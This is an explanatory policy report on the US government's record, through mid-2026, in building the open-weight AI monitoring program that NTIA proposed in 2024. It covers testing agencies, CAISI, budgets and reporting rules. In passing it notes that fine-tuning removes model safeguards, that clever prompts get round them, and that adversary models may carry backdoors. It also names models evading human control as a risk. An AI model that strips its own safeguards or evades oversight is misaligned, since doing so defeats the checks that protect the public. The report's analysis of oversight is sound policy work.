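# Did the United States build the open-weight AI monitoring program its Commerce Department recommended in 2024?

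## What the 2024 report asked the government to build

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make their models available in two main ways. Some keep a model on their own computers and let people use it through a website or a paid connection, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Others publish the model itself, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. By 2024 Meta, Google, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI had all published at least some of their models. On 30 July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the U.S. Commerce Department, advised the President not to restrict downloadable models for now. In its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA also asked the government to set up a monitoring program that would gather evidence on these models, compare it with specified thresholds and be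 ready to act. More than two years later, we can check which parts of that program exist.

### Why publishing a model is final

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output for a given input. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights private and offers the model only through its own or its partners' services.

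Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it (train it further on new data), which takes far less money, computing power and skill than building a model from scratch. Fine-tuning can also remove the developer's safeguards, which make the model refuse or block dangerous requests. People get around the safeguards of closed models too, often with cleverly worded prompts, but the company running a closed model can screen what users send and cut off those who abuse it. NTIA found that such defenses no longer work reliably once the weights are public.

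A developer also cannot undo the release of a model's weights. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, but people who have already downloaded it can pass copies on. Mistral, a French company, released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central operator who could stop the copying. The developer also can't see what people do with the model, because it runs on their machines. This privacy is a reason for a hospital or bank to choose an open-weight model, since it need not send patient or customer data to anyone else, but it also makes misuse hard for a government to detect. A restriction on weights therefore works best before release, and a government that wants to keep that option has to anticipate dangerous capabilities.

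### From executive order to report

President Biden commissioned the report in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which President Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Section 4.6 gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA, 270 days to consult the public and send the President a report with policy recommendations.

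The order limited the task to "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models that are trained on broad data, generally without human labeling, have at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) and suit a wide range of uses. They must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control. A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards meant to prevent such uses.

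NTIA published *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) in the Federal Register on 26 February and gave the public a month to answer its questions. Several of them foreshadowed the program it later proposed. NTIA asked whether anyone can estimate how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, whether there is a way to regain control of weights that are already out and what it would cost, who should lead on which parts of governance, and whether there are measures of risk that "will stand the test of time". The agency received 332 comments, held two public events, and based much of the report on what it heard.

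### Marginal risk and the state of the evidence

NTIA based most of its argument on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. If people can get the same dangerous instructions just as easily from a search engine or a closed chatbot, an open-weight model that provides them adds no marginal risk. NTIA set three conditions. The risk has to be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It also has to be greater than the risk from smaller models and from technology that does not use AI. For a policy that restricts weights, future models have to add risk beyond that of models already in circulation, because a ban cannot recall what people have downloaded. The agency also cautioned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute one more.

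By this measure, NTIA had little evidence of risk in 2024. It said that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than a person could find on the Internet, though it thought future models might. It called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear, partly because attack tools had already been getting easier to obtain for years. It said the extent to which American open-weight models helped rival countries' military research was "unknown".

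NTIA did conclude that open models had already raised the marginal risk of sexual abuse imagery, by making it easy to produce realistic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people without their consent. This was the clearest harm in the report, but most of the models causing it fell outside the executive order's definition, which NTIA treated as starting at 10 billion parameters. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that NTIA singled out, has 860 million. Size was also becoming a poor guide to ability in text models. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was too small to qualify, beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of standard tests. NTIA gave these gaps as one of its reasons for recommending continuous monitoring.

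Timing was a deeper difficulty, because researchers mostly study models that are already out. They can use the results as a baseline, but they cannot measure what the next release will add. NTIA warned that unless research and monitoring improved, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released". This is the best argument for the program and also the hardest demand on it, because a government that tests open-weight models only after release will learn about a dangerous one too late to keep it from the public.

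### Three policies, and why NTIA chose to monitor

NTIA weighed three courses: restrict the weights, monitor the models while building the capacity to respond, or accept and promote openness.

Restriction could mean a ban on publishing certain weights, export controls, licensing, or release in stages to gradually wider groups. It might keep models trained on biological data away from would-be attackers and keep rival countries from building on American models. But it would hinder outside research on AI safety, could push talent and investment abroad, and would not cover models that other countries release. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

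Promoting openness, for example through subsidies or government purchasing, would burden developers least. But NTIA thought a hands-off or promotional policy would leave the government less able to understand and prepare for the risks, and might worsen several of them.

Monitoring appealed to NTIA because it would give the government time to hire people and learn, and would let it aim a later response at a particular risk. But NTIA also expected monitoring across so many parts of government to "require significant investment", impose obligations on companies, including small ones, and put trade secrets at some risk of exposure. It conceded that a poorly executed program could waste public money without reducing the dangers much.

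NTIA chose monitoring because the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It also argued that a ban would cut off further evidence, since researchers learn about open-weight models by having access to them. Researchers do learn this way, but the evidence comes from releases that nobody can reverse, so declining to restrict the models is cautious only if someone is actually monitoring them.

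Views in Washington had also shifted. Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, told the Associated Press that there had been "a strong narrative about risk" a year earlier and that the report took "a more balanced view" (O'Brien, *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now*, 2024). Open-source AI had supporters in both parties. O'Brien reported that JD Vance, then Donald Trump's running mate, had also spoken in favor of it.

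### Collect, evaluate, act

The first of the program's three steps is to collect evidence. NTIA asked the government to standardize testing and auditing methods, and to encourage audits of certain closed models or, where it had the legal authority, require them. The program covers closed models because open-weight models tend to acquire the abilities of the leading closed ones within months or years, so testing a closed model today gives warning of what the public will be able to download later. NTIA's example of such testing was the U.S. AI Safety Institute's plan to test leading models before and after their release. The institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025. NTIA also wanted independent researchers to have access to closed models, and it wanted the government to write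 criteria for which dual-use foundation models should be tested before anyone publishes their weights, with the test results made public as far as possible.

NTIA also wanted agencies to gather evidence through research, doing some of it themselves and supporting the rest with grants or access to computing power. The research was to cover both the technology and its effects on privacy, law and how people behave, because a laboratory test of a model cannot show what people will do with it.

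The most distinctive part of the first step is what NTIA called a portfolio of risk cases. For each risk that future open-weight models might bring, including unlikely ones, the government would keep three things on file:

- one or more leading indicators, meaning measurements that give early warning of the risk;
- a threshold for each indicator, the value at which the government should consider acting;
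- a set of policy responses that could reduce the risk.

An indicator can be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate things outside the model. It can also be social, such as how widely people have adopted a system, or how easily they can buy a material that becomes dangerous when combined with AI. NTIA wanted officials to consider the benefits of open-weight models when setting the thresholds, and to ask, for each risk, whether a measure further downstream would do more good than restricting the weights.

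The second step, evaluation, starts with measuring what NTIA called the "policymaking runway," the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and appearing in open-weight ones. If the runway is a year, officials who see something alarming in a closed model have about a year to decide whether to allow its open release. If it is three months, they need to have decided already. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a web edition of one chapter, gives commenters' estimates in a note, and they varied a good deal. The Center for AI Policy put the gap at around a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, counted about eight months between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the first open models to rival it, compared with about 28 months for an earlier generation. Meta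 thought no general estimate was possible. NTIA itself adopted no figure, which left the measuring to the program.

Evaluation also required better definitions. NTIA thought the number of parameters or the amount of training computation could serve as a first filter, but that progress in methods would make any single number obsolete. It listed ten factors for officials to weigh, including the training data, the number of people using the model, its measured performance on particular tasks and the kinds of information it can process, such as genetic data. Applying these factors would take technical specialists, social scientists, lawyers and policy analysts, and NTIA urged the government to keep hiring people with these skills.

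The third step is to act. The strictest option was to keep a model from the public altogether. The government could also forbid publication of the weights but let people use the model through a hosted service, or require hosting sites to keep certain weights off their platforms. NTIA thought limits on access would burden open development heavily and "should require significant evidence of risk". Many of the alternatives don't restrict the weights, such as controls on physical materials, better filters against fraudulent email, and limits on access to datasets on dangerous weapons. The agency also pointed out that how well limits on weights work depends in large part on whether other countries adopt similar ones.

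These recommendations contain two different tests for action. Under the first step, the government should consider intervening when an indicator meets its threshold. Under the third, the thresholds have to be crossed "such that the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". Read together, they require officials to weigh risks against benefits before acting, even after a threshold is met.

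### The worked example

In an appendix, NTIA applied the whole procedure to one risk. The risk is that foundation models could enable more people to make a weapon, which would raise the chance that a malicious person inside the country makes and uses one. The appendix does not specify the weapon.

The example has two indicators. The first is how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, from a specialized doctorate down to no special training. The second is where that person can get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier down to a local shop. To measure these, evaluators would first red-team the most advanced open and closed models, deliberately trying to get dangerous help from them. Subject experts would then judge how useful the help was and whether it included a way to use materials that are easier to buy.

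Officials would look up the two values in a grid whose cells list the responses to consider. "Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting access to specific materials. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models with certain kinds of data, such as biological or chemical data.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
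|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or Internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
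| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

If a model allows someone with a specialized master's degree to make the weapon from materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restriction, the government should consider restricting either the relevant class of models or the materials. If the law already regulates the materials heavily and the model can guide an average person through the work, limits on models are the only response left in the grid. Such limits appear in 11 of the 16 cells, although the press took the report as an endorsement of openness.

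NTIA called this a template because it shows how a decision might be made and does not propose real thresholds. Subject experts would have to write and maintain the actual cases, and agencies that already monitored AI risks in their own fields should keep the lead there. The template leaves the hard questions open, including how often a model must succeed before an official may say that it "enables" a hobbyist, how many people should take part in the trial, and who runs it. Without answers, two competent evaluators could place the same model in different columns.

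### No agency, no deadline, no budget

NTIA wrote that the government could not, at the time, effectively monitor or respond to many of the risks from foundation models. A large part of its recommendation was to build that capacity.

The report did not say who should build the monitoring program. Its recommendations are almost always addressed to "the federal government" or "the U.S. government." It cites the AI Safety Institute, the Copyright Office's study of AI, and an Energy Department initiative to examine models on the department's supercomputers as examples of useful work already planned. The appendix refers to the "government agency responsible for managing the risk scenario" without identifying it. In the fact sheet it issued with the report, NTIA (2024) called for "an ongoing program" but did not assign it to anyone either.

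The report also sets no deadline for any of the three steps, and gives no budget beyond its remark about significant investment. The $2.6 billion it mentions was requested in January 2023 for a national pool of research computing. NTIA suggested that existing statutes such as the Export Administration Act might support restrictions, or that Congress could pass new statutes, but said it had not considered the question of legal powers in detail.

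NTIA's limited authority is part of the explanation. In its press release on the report, NTIA (2024) described itself as the agency that "advises the President on telecommunications and information policy issues". It could not give orders to NIST or the Energy Department, and Section 4.6 of the executive order had asked only for recommendations. Somebody with more authority would have to assign the work and fund it. Still, NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked a capacity but left open who should build it, by when and with what funds, which made the report easy to praise and then set aside.

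Because NTIA gave no plan of work, there is no official checklist against which to hold the government's later record. Its recommendations do yield six tests:

1. Information from developers and users. Does any agency regularly receive what developers know about their models, and learn how people use open-weight models after release?
2. Government testing. Does the government test leading closed models and open-weight models for dangerous capabilities, early enough to give warning, and publish what it can?
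3. Measurement of the runway. Does an agency measure, repeatedly and by a stated method, how long open-weight models take to match closed ones?
4. Written thresholds. Is there, for even one named risk, a document that sets out the indicators, the value at which officials should consider acting and the possible responses?
5. Staff and authority. Do the agencies involved have the experts, the money and the legal powers that the work requires?
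6. Ability to act. When a test or a measurement turns up something serious, is there an official with the duty to decide on a response and the means to carry it out?

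## Which agencies were given the work, and with what means

President Biden left office less than six months after NTIA published its report. Before leaving, he assigned much of the testing NTIA had asked for, mainly to NIST's AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. Open-weight models were a small part of these assignments, and the tests were due after his term ended.

### The October 2024 memorandum

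Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024. Its public text includes the agency names and dates that NTIA's report lacked. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has an unofficial copy, *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). Section 3.3 of the memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for companies willing to have their models tested, before or after release. The institute was to run unclassified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and how far they could act on their own.

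Within 180 days, the institute had to test at least two frontier models (the most capable of their time) before their release, if companies cooperated. It also had to write guidance for developers on measuring and reducing misuse. Within 270 days, and every year after that, it had to report to the President on the test results, whether the models needed further safeguards, and how adequate the testing methods were.

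Biden gave the classified work to agencies that already handled the relevant secrets. The National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days to build the capacity to test how much AI models could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department had 120 days to build the capacity to test models for nuclear and radiological risks, mainly through its National Nuclear Security Administration. The Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was to keep applying the institute's guidance to critical infrastructure. Every agency that ran or funded AI safety tests had to send the institute the results within 30 days of finishing the tests.

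Section 3.3 mentions open-weight models once, in Energy's assignment. The department had to arrange the technical and legal means to bring open-weight, proprietary and government models into its testing facilities quickly and securely. It was to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model and, where appropriate, to test fine-tuned versions as well as the original. Testing fine-tuned versions is especially useful for open-weight models because anyone can alter them, so a test of the original alone would understate what an attacker could get. But the 30 days start when the nuclear agency receives the model, and the section does not tie that date to the model's public release.

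Under another provision, the National Science Foundation was to bring universities and scientific publishers together to develop voluntary practices for publishing biological and chemical models and datasets that someone could misuse. Such models can be dangerous even when they are too small to meet the 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. NTIA had noticed the same gap with image generators.

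Under the memorandum, if the institute or another agency concluded that someone could use a dual-use foundation model to do significant harm to public safety, the institute would tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk. A company that runs a closed model can act on such advice within days by adding a filter or withdrawing a feature, but once a company has published a model's weights, it can do little except change its next model. Section 3.3 did not assign any agency to measure the policymaking runway or write the indicators and thresholds NTIA had described.

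The schedule was another weakness, because the testing deadlines fell under the next administration. The first, which gave the NSA and the Department of Energy 120 days, was 21 February 2025, a month after that administration took office. The institute's first report to the President was due on 21 July.

### An interagency taskforce

The institute set up one body before the change of government, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it announced on 20 November 2024 and chaired. The member agencies would develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the initial members: the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. Pacific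 Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten, described the work as addressing security concerns about AI (PNNL 2024).

The taskforce was a sensible answer to NTIA's complaint that the government lacked the capacity to monitor AI risks. Few people can both test a language model and judge whether its advice on nerve agents would work. Those who can judge the advice mostly work in laboratories and security agencies, and the taskforce let the institute reach them without hiring them.

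Its scope was narrower than NTIA's, though. The announcement lists nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. It omits open weights and sexual abuse imagery, the one harm for which NTIA thought the evidence against open models was already clear. NTIA had also wanted social scientists and lawyers to help evaluate the evidence, but the initial members came mostly from defense and the natural sciences.

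TRAINS continued after the administration that created it left office. In a May 2026 update, NIST said that more than ten agencies were participating and that the taskforce was still expanding under CAISI.

### Draft guidance for developers

The institute's guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, dealt with open weights more directly. NIST released a first draft on 26 July 2024, four days before NTIA's report, and a second on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts commented on the first draft, and the institute revised it partly to make it useful to developers of open models and proportionate to their circumstances.

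The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is voluntary and mainly addresses the company that first develops a model. Before training, the company writes a "threat profile" for each way someone might misuse the model, describing the attacker, the steps that lead to the harm, and which of those steps the model would help with. The company then estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm, counting only the risk the model adds. It chooses safeguards to match that risk, tests the model and the safeguards, and considers changing or delaying the release if the remaining risk is too high.

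The approach in AI 800-1 closely resembles NTIA's portfolio of risk cases. Both identify a danger, attach measurements to it and prepare a response in advance. But NTIA wanted the government to maintain the risk cases and choose the thresholds, whereas under AI 800-1 each developer maintains its own and decides how much risk to tolerate. Two companies could both follow the guidance, measure the same ability in their models and reach opposite decisions about publishing the weights.

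Most of the advice on open weights is in an appendix of possible measures. A developer might first offer a model through a hosted service, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later. It should bear in mind that the options for rolling back a release are "severely limited" once the weights are widely available. It might use training methods that make the safeguards harder to remove through later fine-tuning. After release, it could keep a channel open for reports of misuse and work with hosting sites to deal with altered versions distributed for harmful purposes.

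Two recommendations in the main text matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones. Testers should consider every level of access an attacker might have, up to direct access to the model's code and parameters, which a download provides. Developers should also consider leaving a "margin of safety" between the risk they estimate and the risk the model may actually pose, since attackers keep finding new ways to misuse or improve a model after its release. If the margin turns out too small, a company that runs a closed model can correct it later, but a developer that publishes the weights has to get it right before release.

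The guidance was easy to issue because nobody has to follow it or report to the government, but that also made it a weak monitoring tool. It was still a draft when the administration changed, with comments open until 15 March 2025. Werner (2024) later added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* that the project was still active in August 2025. The institute had based the guidance partly on Executive Order 14110 and partly on a statute, the National AI Initiative Act, so the guidance did not lose its whole basis when President Trump rescinded the order.

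### From safety institute to CAISI

Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, ending the instructions under which NTIA had written its report, but the AI Safety Institute stayed at NIST and kept its name for another four months. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

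Lutnick presented this as a break with the past. In remarks quoted by CIO Dive, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But he also wanted the center to be industry's main contact for testing and to look for vulnerabilities in U.S. and foreign AI systems. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published on an advocacy group's website, includes a statement welcoming the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Nearly a year later, Tom's Hardware also judged, in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, that the center's core function had remained largely the same.

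That judgment seems right for the testing of security risks, but two changes bear on NTIA's program. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the center was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NTIA had wanted the government to keep files on unlikely risks too. How much the new wording excludes depends on who applies it. In 2024 NTIA had found no current model that gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than the Internet did, so a strict reader could have called even that risk undemonstrated, though Lutnick plainly did not mean to drop it.

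The other change is that the center must now, according to its page on NIST's website, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. NTIA had pointed out that restrictions on weights work well only if other countries adopt similar ones. If the center's tests one day justified a restriction, it would be poorly placed to ask other countries for similar ones while also arguing against their AI rules.

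### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration set out its own program in *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan covers open-weight models and AI evaluation in separate passages and assigns them to different agencies (text in AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

The passage on open-weight models lists their advantages. Startups can adapt them without depending on one supplier. Businesses and government offices can use them on data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and academics often need the weights for rigorous experiments. The administration also saw "geostrategic value" in American open models becoming a global standard. It left the decision to publish to developers and wanted the government to create a supportive environment for those who do. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support somewhat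 unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

FedScoop counted five recommended steps. Four of them concern computing power and research:

- a financial market that would let startups and academics buy computing time without long contracts;
- more private-sector computing, models and data for the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool for researchers;
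- a lasting organization to run that pool;
- a new national research plan, led by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

The Plan assigned the remaining step to NTIA, which was to bring interested parties together and "help drive adoption" of open models among smaller companies. None of the five steps involves looking for risks. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* noted that NTIA had run the public consultation on open weights under Biden. NTIA declined in 2024 to recommend a policy of promoting openness, but a year later the Plan gave it the task of promoting open models.

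NTIA does not appear to have followed up publicly on either idea. It did hold a listening session under the Action Plan on 23 March 2026, but NTIA's *Innovation Fund AI RAN Listening Session* shows that the subject was the use of AI in wireless networks. That subject is closer to the agency's usual telecommunications work, and the change may have as much to do with its expertise as with politics. NTIA never had laboratories for testing models, but it did have a detailed account of the questions that testing should answer. The Plan's open-weight passage does not assign that work to another agency.

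The evaluation passages put CAISI in the lead. It was to test frontier AI systems for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers," with help from agencies with expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It was also to assess adversaries' AI systems for security vulnerabilities, foreign influence and backdoors (hidden behaviors planted in a model). Those assessments were to cover the capabilities of American and rival systems and how widely people have adopted foreign ones.

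The administration's reason for testing American frontier models was that their risks are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". NTIA had made nearly the same argument for testing closed models, but its concern was that members of the public would get the capability next by downloading an open-weight model. Both concerns apply when a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, which CAISI assessed in 2026. But the Plan's coverage of open-weight models depends partly on the developer's nationality, which makes no difference to someone who wants help with a weapon. A Chinese open-weight model falls under the Plan's instruction on adversaries whether or not it is among the most capable. An American one falls under the evaluation passage only if it counts as a frontier system, and a French one that trails the leaders has no obvious place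 in the Plan.

Still, the Plan gave the government's tester a firmer political position than it had in early 2025. It also assigned CAISI one measurement NTIA had wanted, the adoption of AI systems, although only for foreign systems. The Plan includes a good part of NTIA's first step, collecting evidence, but its evaluation passages do not separately address models that cannot be recalled.

### Who holds which task

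By the summer of 2026, two administrations had assigned the work to several agencies. The 2024 memorandum first divided the testing among agencies, and the Action Plan added to those assignments. An executive order of 2 June 2026 then gave further tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. The table lists the main assignments.

| Body | Main assignments | Place of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
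| CAISI | Leads tests of frontier models and of adversaries' models; chairs TRAINS | Tests some of them, but the Plan's evaluation passages do not single them out |
| NSA | Classified tests of cyber capabilities, under the 2024 memorandum; tasks under the June 2026 order | Not named in its 2024 assignment |
| Energy Department | Classified tests of nuclear and radiological risk; ten laboratories in TRAINS | Named in its 2024 assignment |
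| CISA | Applies testing guidance to infrastructure; adds AI to its incident playbooks; tasks under the June 2026 order | Not named in its 2024 assignment |
| NTIA | Brings businesses and others together, under the Action Plan | Promotes their adoption |
| OSTP | Leads the national plan for AI research | The research plan is one of the steps to support them |

The Office of the National Cyber Director, another White House office, has a supporting role in the Action Plan's arrangements for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities, but its influence may go further. On 26 June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and OSTP head Michael Kratsios about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its test findings, and called for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). The letter suggests that Budd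 thought the decision lay with the White House rather than with CAISI, though it does not prove that either man gave such an order.

NTIA had assumed that agencies with experience of a particular risk would keep the lead on it, so dividing the work is consistent with its advice. A nuclear laboratory can tell whether a model contains too much information about uranium enrichment, and CAISI can tell how the model compares with its rivals. But someone also has to decide whether the two findings together justify keeping the weights private, and none of the assignments in the table includes that decision.

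### Money, staff and directors

CAISI's budget is small for what the two administrations have asked of it, and published figures for it differ. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the center to have more money, put its operating budget at $15 million and concluded that the center could not adequately do its part in preparing the government for advanced AI. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a company blog post and a weaker source, gives $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in the two years before. If the lower figure is right, the center's budget did not increase in the year after the Action Plan gave it more work.

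The Plan calls for CAISI to test frontier and foreign models. It also gives CAISI a part in writing evaluation guidelines for other agencies, holding evaluation meetings at least twice a year, developing ways to interpret and control AI systems, organizing a hackathon, gathering intelligence on foreign projects, setting up a center for sharing threat information and preparing for AI incidents. Several of these are joint tasks that other agencies lead or pay for, but $10 million or $15 million still has to cover CAISI's share of them as well as its testing.

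People in both Congress and the White House have acknowledged the shortage. Kratsios told a House hearing on 14 January 2026 that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources," FedScoop reported. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who questioned him, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The published budget figures are between a tenth and about a seventh of that.

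Hiring is harder for the government than for the companies whose models it tests. The Action Plan told agencies to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers, and in March 2026 CAISI invited experts to express interest in working there (Smith, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). The next month, Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, became the center's director and lost the post after four days. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take it, according to Tom's Hardware. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, and MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, wrote that the White House had him removed after it realized he had worked for the company.

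It is reasonable to worry about a regulator or tester who comes from a company being tested. Burns had dealt with the financial side by surrendering his shares. Nearly everyone who has tested the most advanced models first-hand has worked for one of a handful of companies, so disqualifying candidates for past employment alone would leave very few. Others with the same background will have noticed what he lost by taking the job.

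Chris Fall replaced Burns in April and resigned on 20 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the resignation, and the Commerce Department confirmed it. The department gave no reason and promised a new director within weeks, Quartz (2026) reported. Arvind Raman became acting head of CAISI while also running NIST, a job he had started only in June. CAISI had three people in charge in about four months. Its staff can continue running tests under an acting director, but without a permanent one the office is in a weak position to argue with the White House about what it may publish or with Congress about its budget.

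CISA lost nearly 1,000 positions during the Trump administration, according to New India Abroad. The outlet also reports that Madhu Gottumukkala, then in charge of the agency, argued in November 2025 for more hiring to counter Russian and Chinese hackers. The cuts were agency-wide, and it is unclear how many of the people affected worked on AI. But CISA would have to help power companies and hospitals if an open-weight model made them easier to attack, and such defenses are among the few responses that still work after a model's weights are released.

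### Computers to run the models on

A government can test a closed model through the developer's service or ask the developer for special access. To test an open-weight model, it needs its own computers or a supplier that will run the model for it. The largest models require many expensive chips, and a team that tests each important release within days or weeks needs those chips at short notice.

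In February 2026 NIST began looking for a company to host and run open-weight models. It published a "sources sought" notice, which asks companies what they could offer and does not commit the government to buying anything. Hansen, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, quoted NIST as saying that CAISI "requires access to open-weight AI model hosting and inference services" to carry out its work under the Action Plan. (Inference means running a trained model to get output from it.) Suppliers would have to set up newly released models quickly, add capacity quickly when needed, keep the service reliable and show that the models ran accurately. NIST did not want them to keep the data from the tests.

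The accuracy requirement matters because suppliers often compress a model or change its settings to save money, and a degraded model can score below its real ability. CAISI would then underestimate what an attacker with an unaltered copy could do. The ban on keeping data also makes sense, because the questions in a test of weapons knowledge are sensitive.

Of all the documents from this period, the notice comes closest to the practical side of NTIA's program. In it, NIST anticipates that the government will have to test open-weight models repeatedly, soon after each release. The notice also shows that preparations were late. NTIA had recommended testing in July 2024, and the Action Plan had put CAISI in charge a year later, but in early 2026 NIST was still asking who could run the models. Replies were due by 10 March. NIST expected to request price quotations in the second quarter of the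 fiscal year, which ended three weeks after that deadline, and possibly make an award in the third, between April and June 2026.

CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a model released on 16 June 2026, so it had some means of testing a new open-weight model. The assessment does not show that NIST had awarded the contract, because the center could have used government computers or bought access from a commercial host without it. A team can improvise a test of one important model, but a program that follows dozens of releases a year needs a standing arrangement.

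### An office without a statute

CAISI's weakest point may be its legal position. The center had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, when Tom's Hardware noted that Congress had passed none of the bills introduced to provide it. The Commerce Secretary changed the center's name and purpose by announcement in June 2025, and a successor could do the same. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, asked Congress in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* to authorize CAISI, increase its funding and protect its mission "against political turnover."

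A 2026 Senate bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (S. 3952), would establish the center in law, with a consortium of outside participants and a program of shared AI testing facilities. According to Congress.wiki (2026), an unofficial site, it would also extend through 2035 NIST's special authority to hire technical experts and require outside audits. In the House, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft would authorize three years of funding for CAISI, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance consultancy. The firm expected opposition to a part of the draft that would override state AI laws to slow the draft down or break it up.

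Either proposal would make the center harder to abolish or redirect. Funding is less certain, because Congress would have to pass a separate appropriation after authorizing the spending. The Senate bill would also leave most testing voluntary, so even if CAISI were secure and had more experts and better computers, a developer could still decline to show the government a powerful model before publishing its weights.

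## Information from developers and about use

Even if a company will not let the government test a model, officials can learn about the model from the company's records and from the people who use it. NTIA wanted the government to collect both kinds of information, and to compel disclosure where appropriate. The government has tried to compel disclosure once, and only from developers.

### The reporting rule of 2024

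Executive Order 14110, under which NTIA wrote its report, also required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that train very large models. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry for national defense. The order set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in total during training, or a thousand times fewer for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers above the threshold had to give the department their development plans and test results, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. eyes curbs on China's access to AI software behind apps* (2024). When the article appeared in May 2024, the research institute Epoch AI thought Google's Gemini Ultra was close to the main threshold, but no model was known to have crossed it.

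In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, proposed a standing rule to carry out the order. A company would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if it was doing either of the following, or planned to within six months:

- training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations;
- acquiring or holding a computing cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

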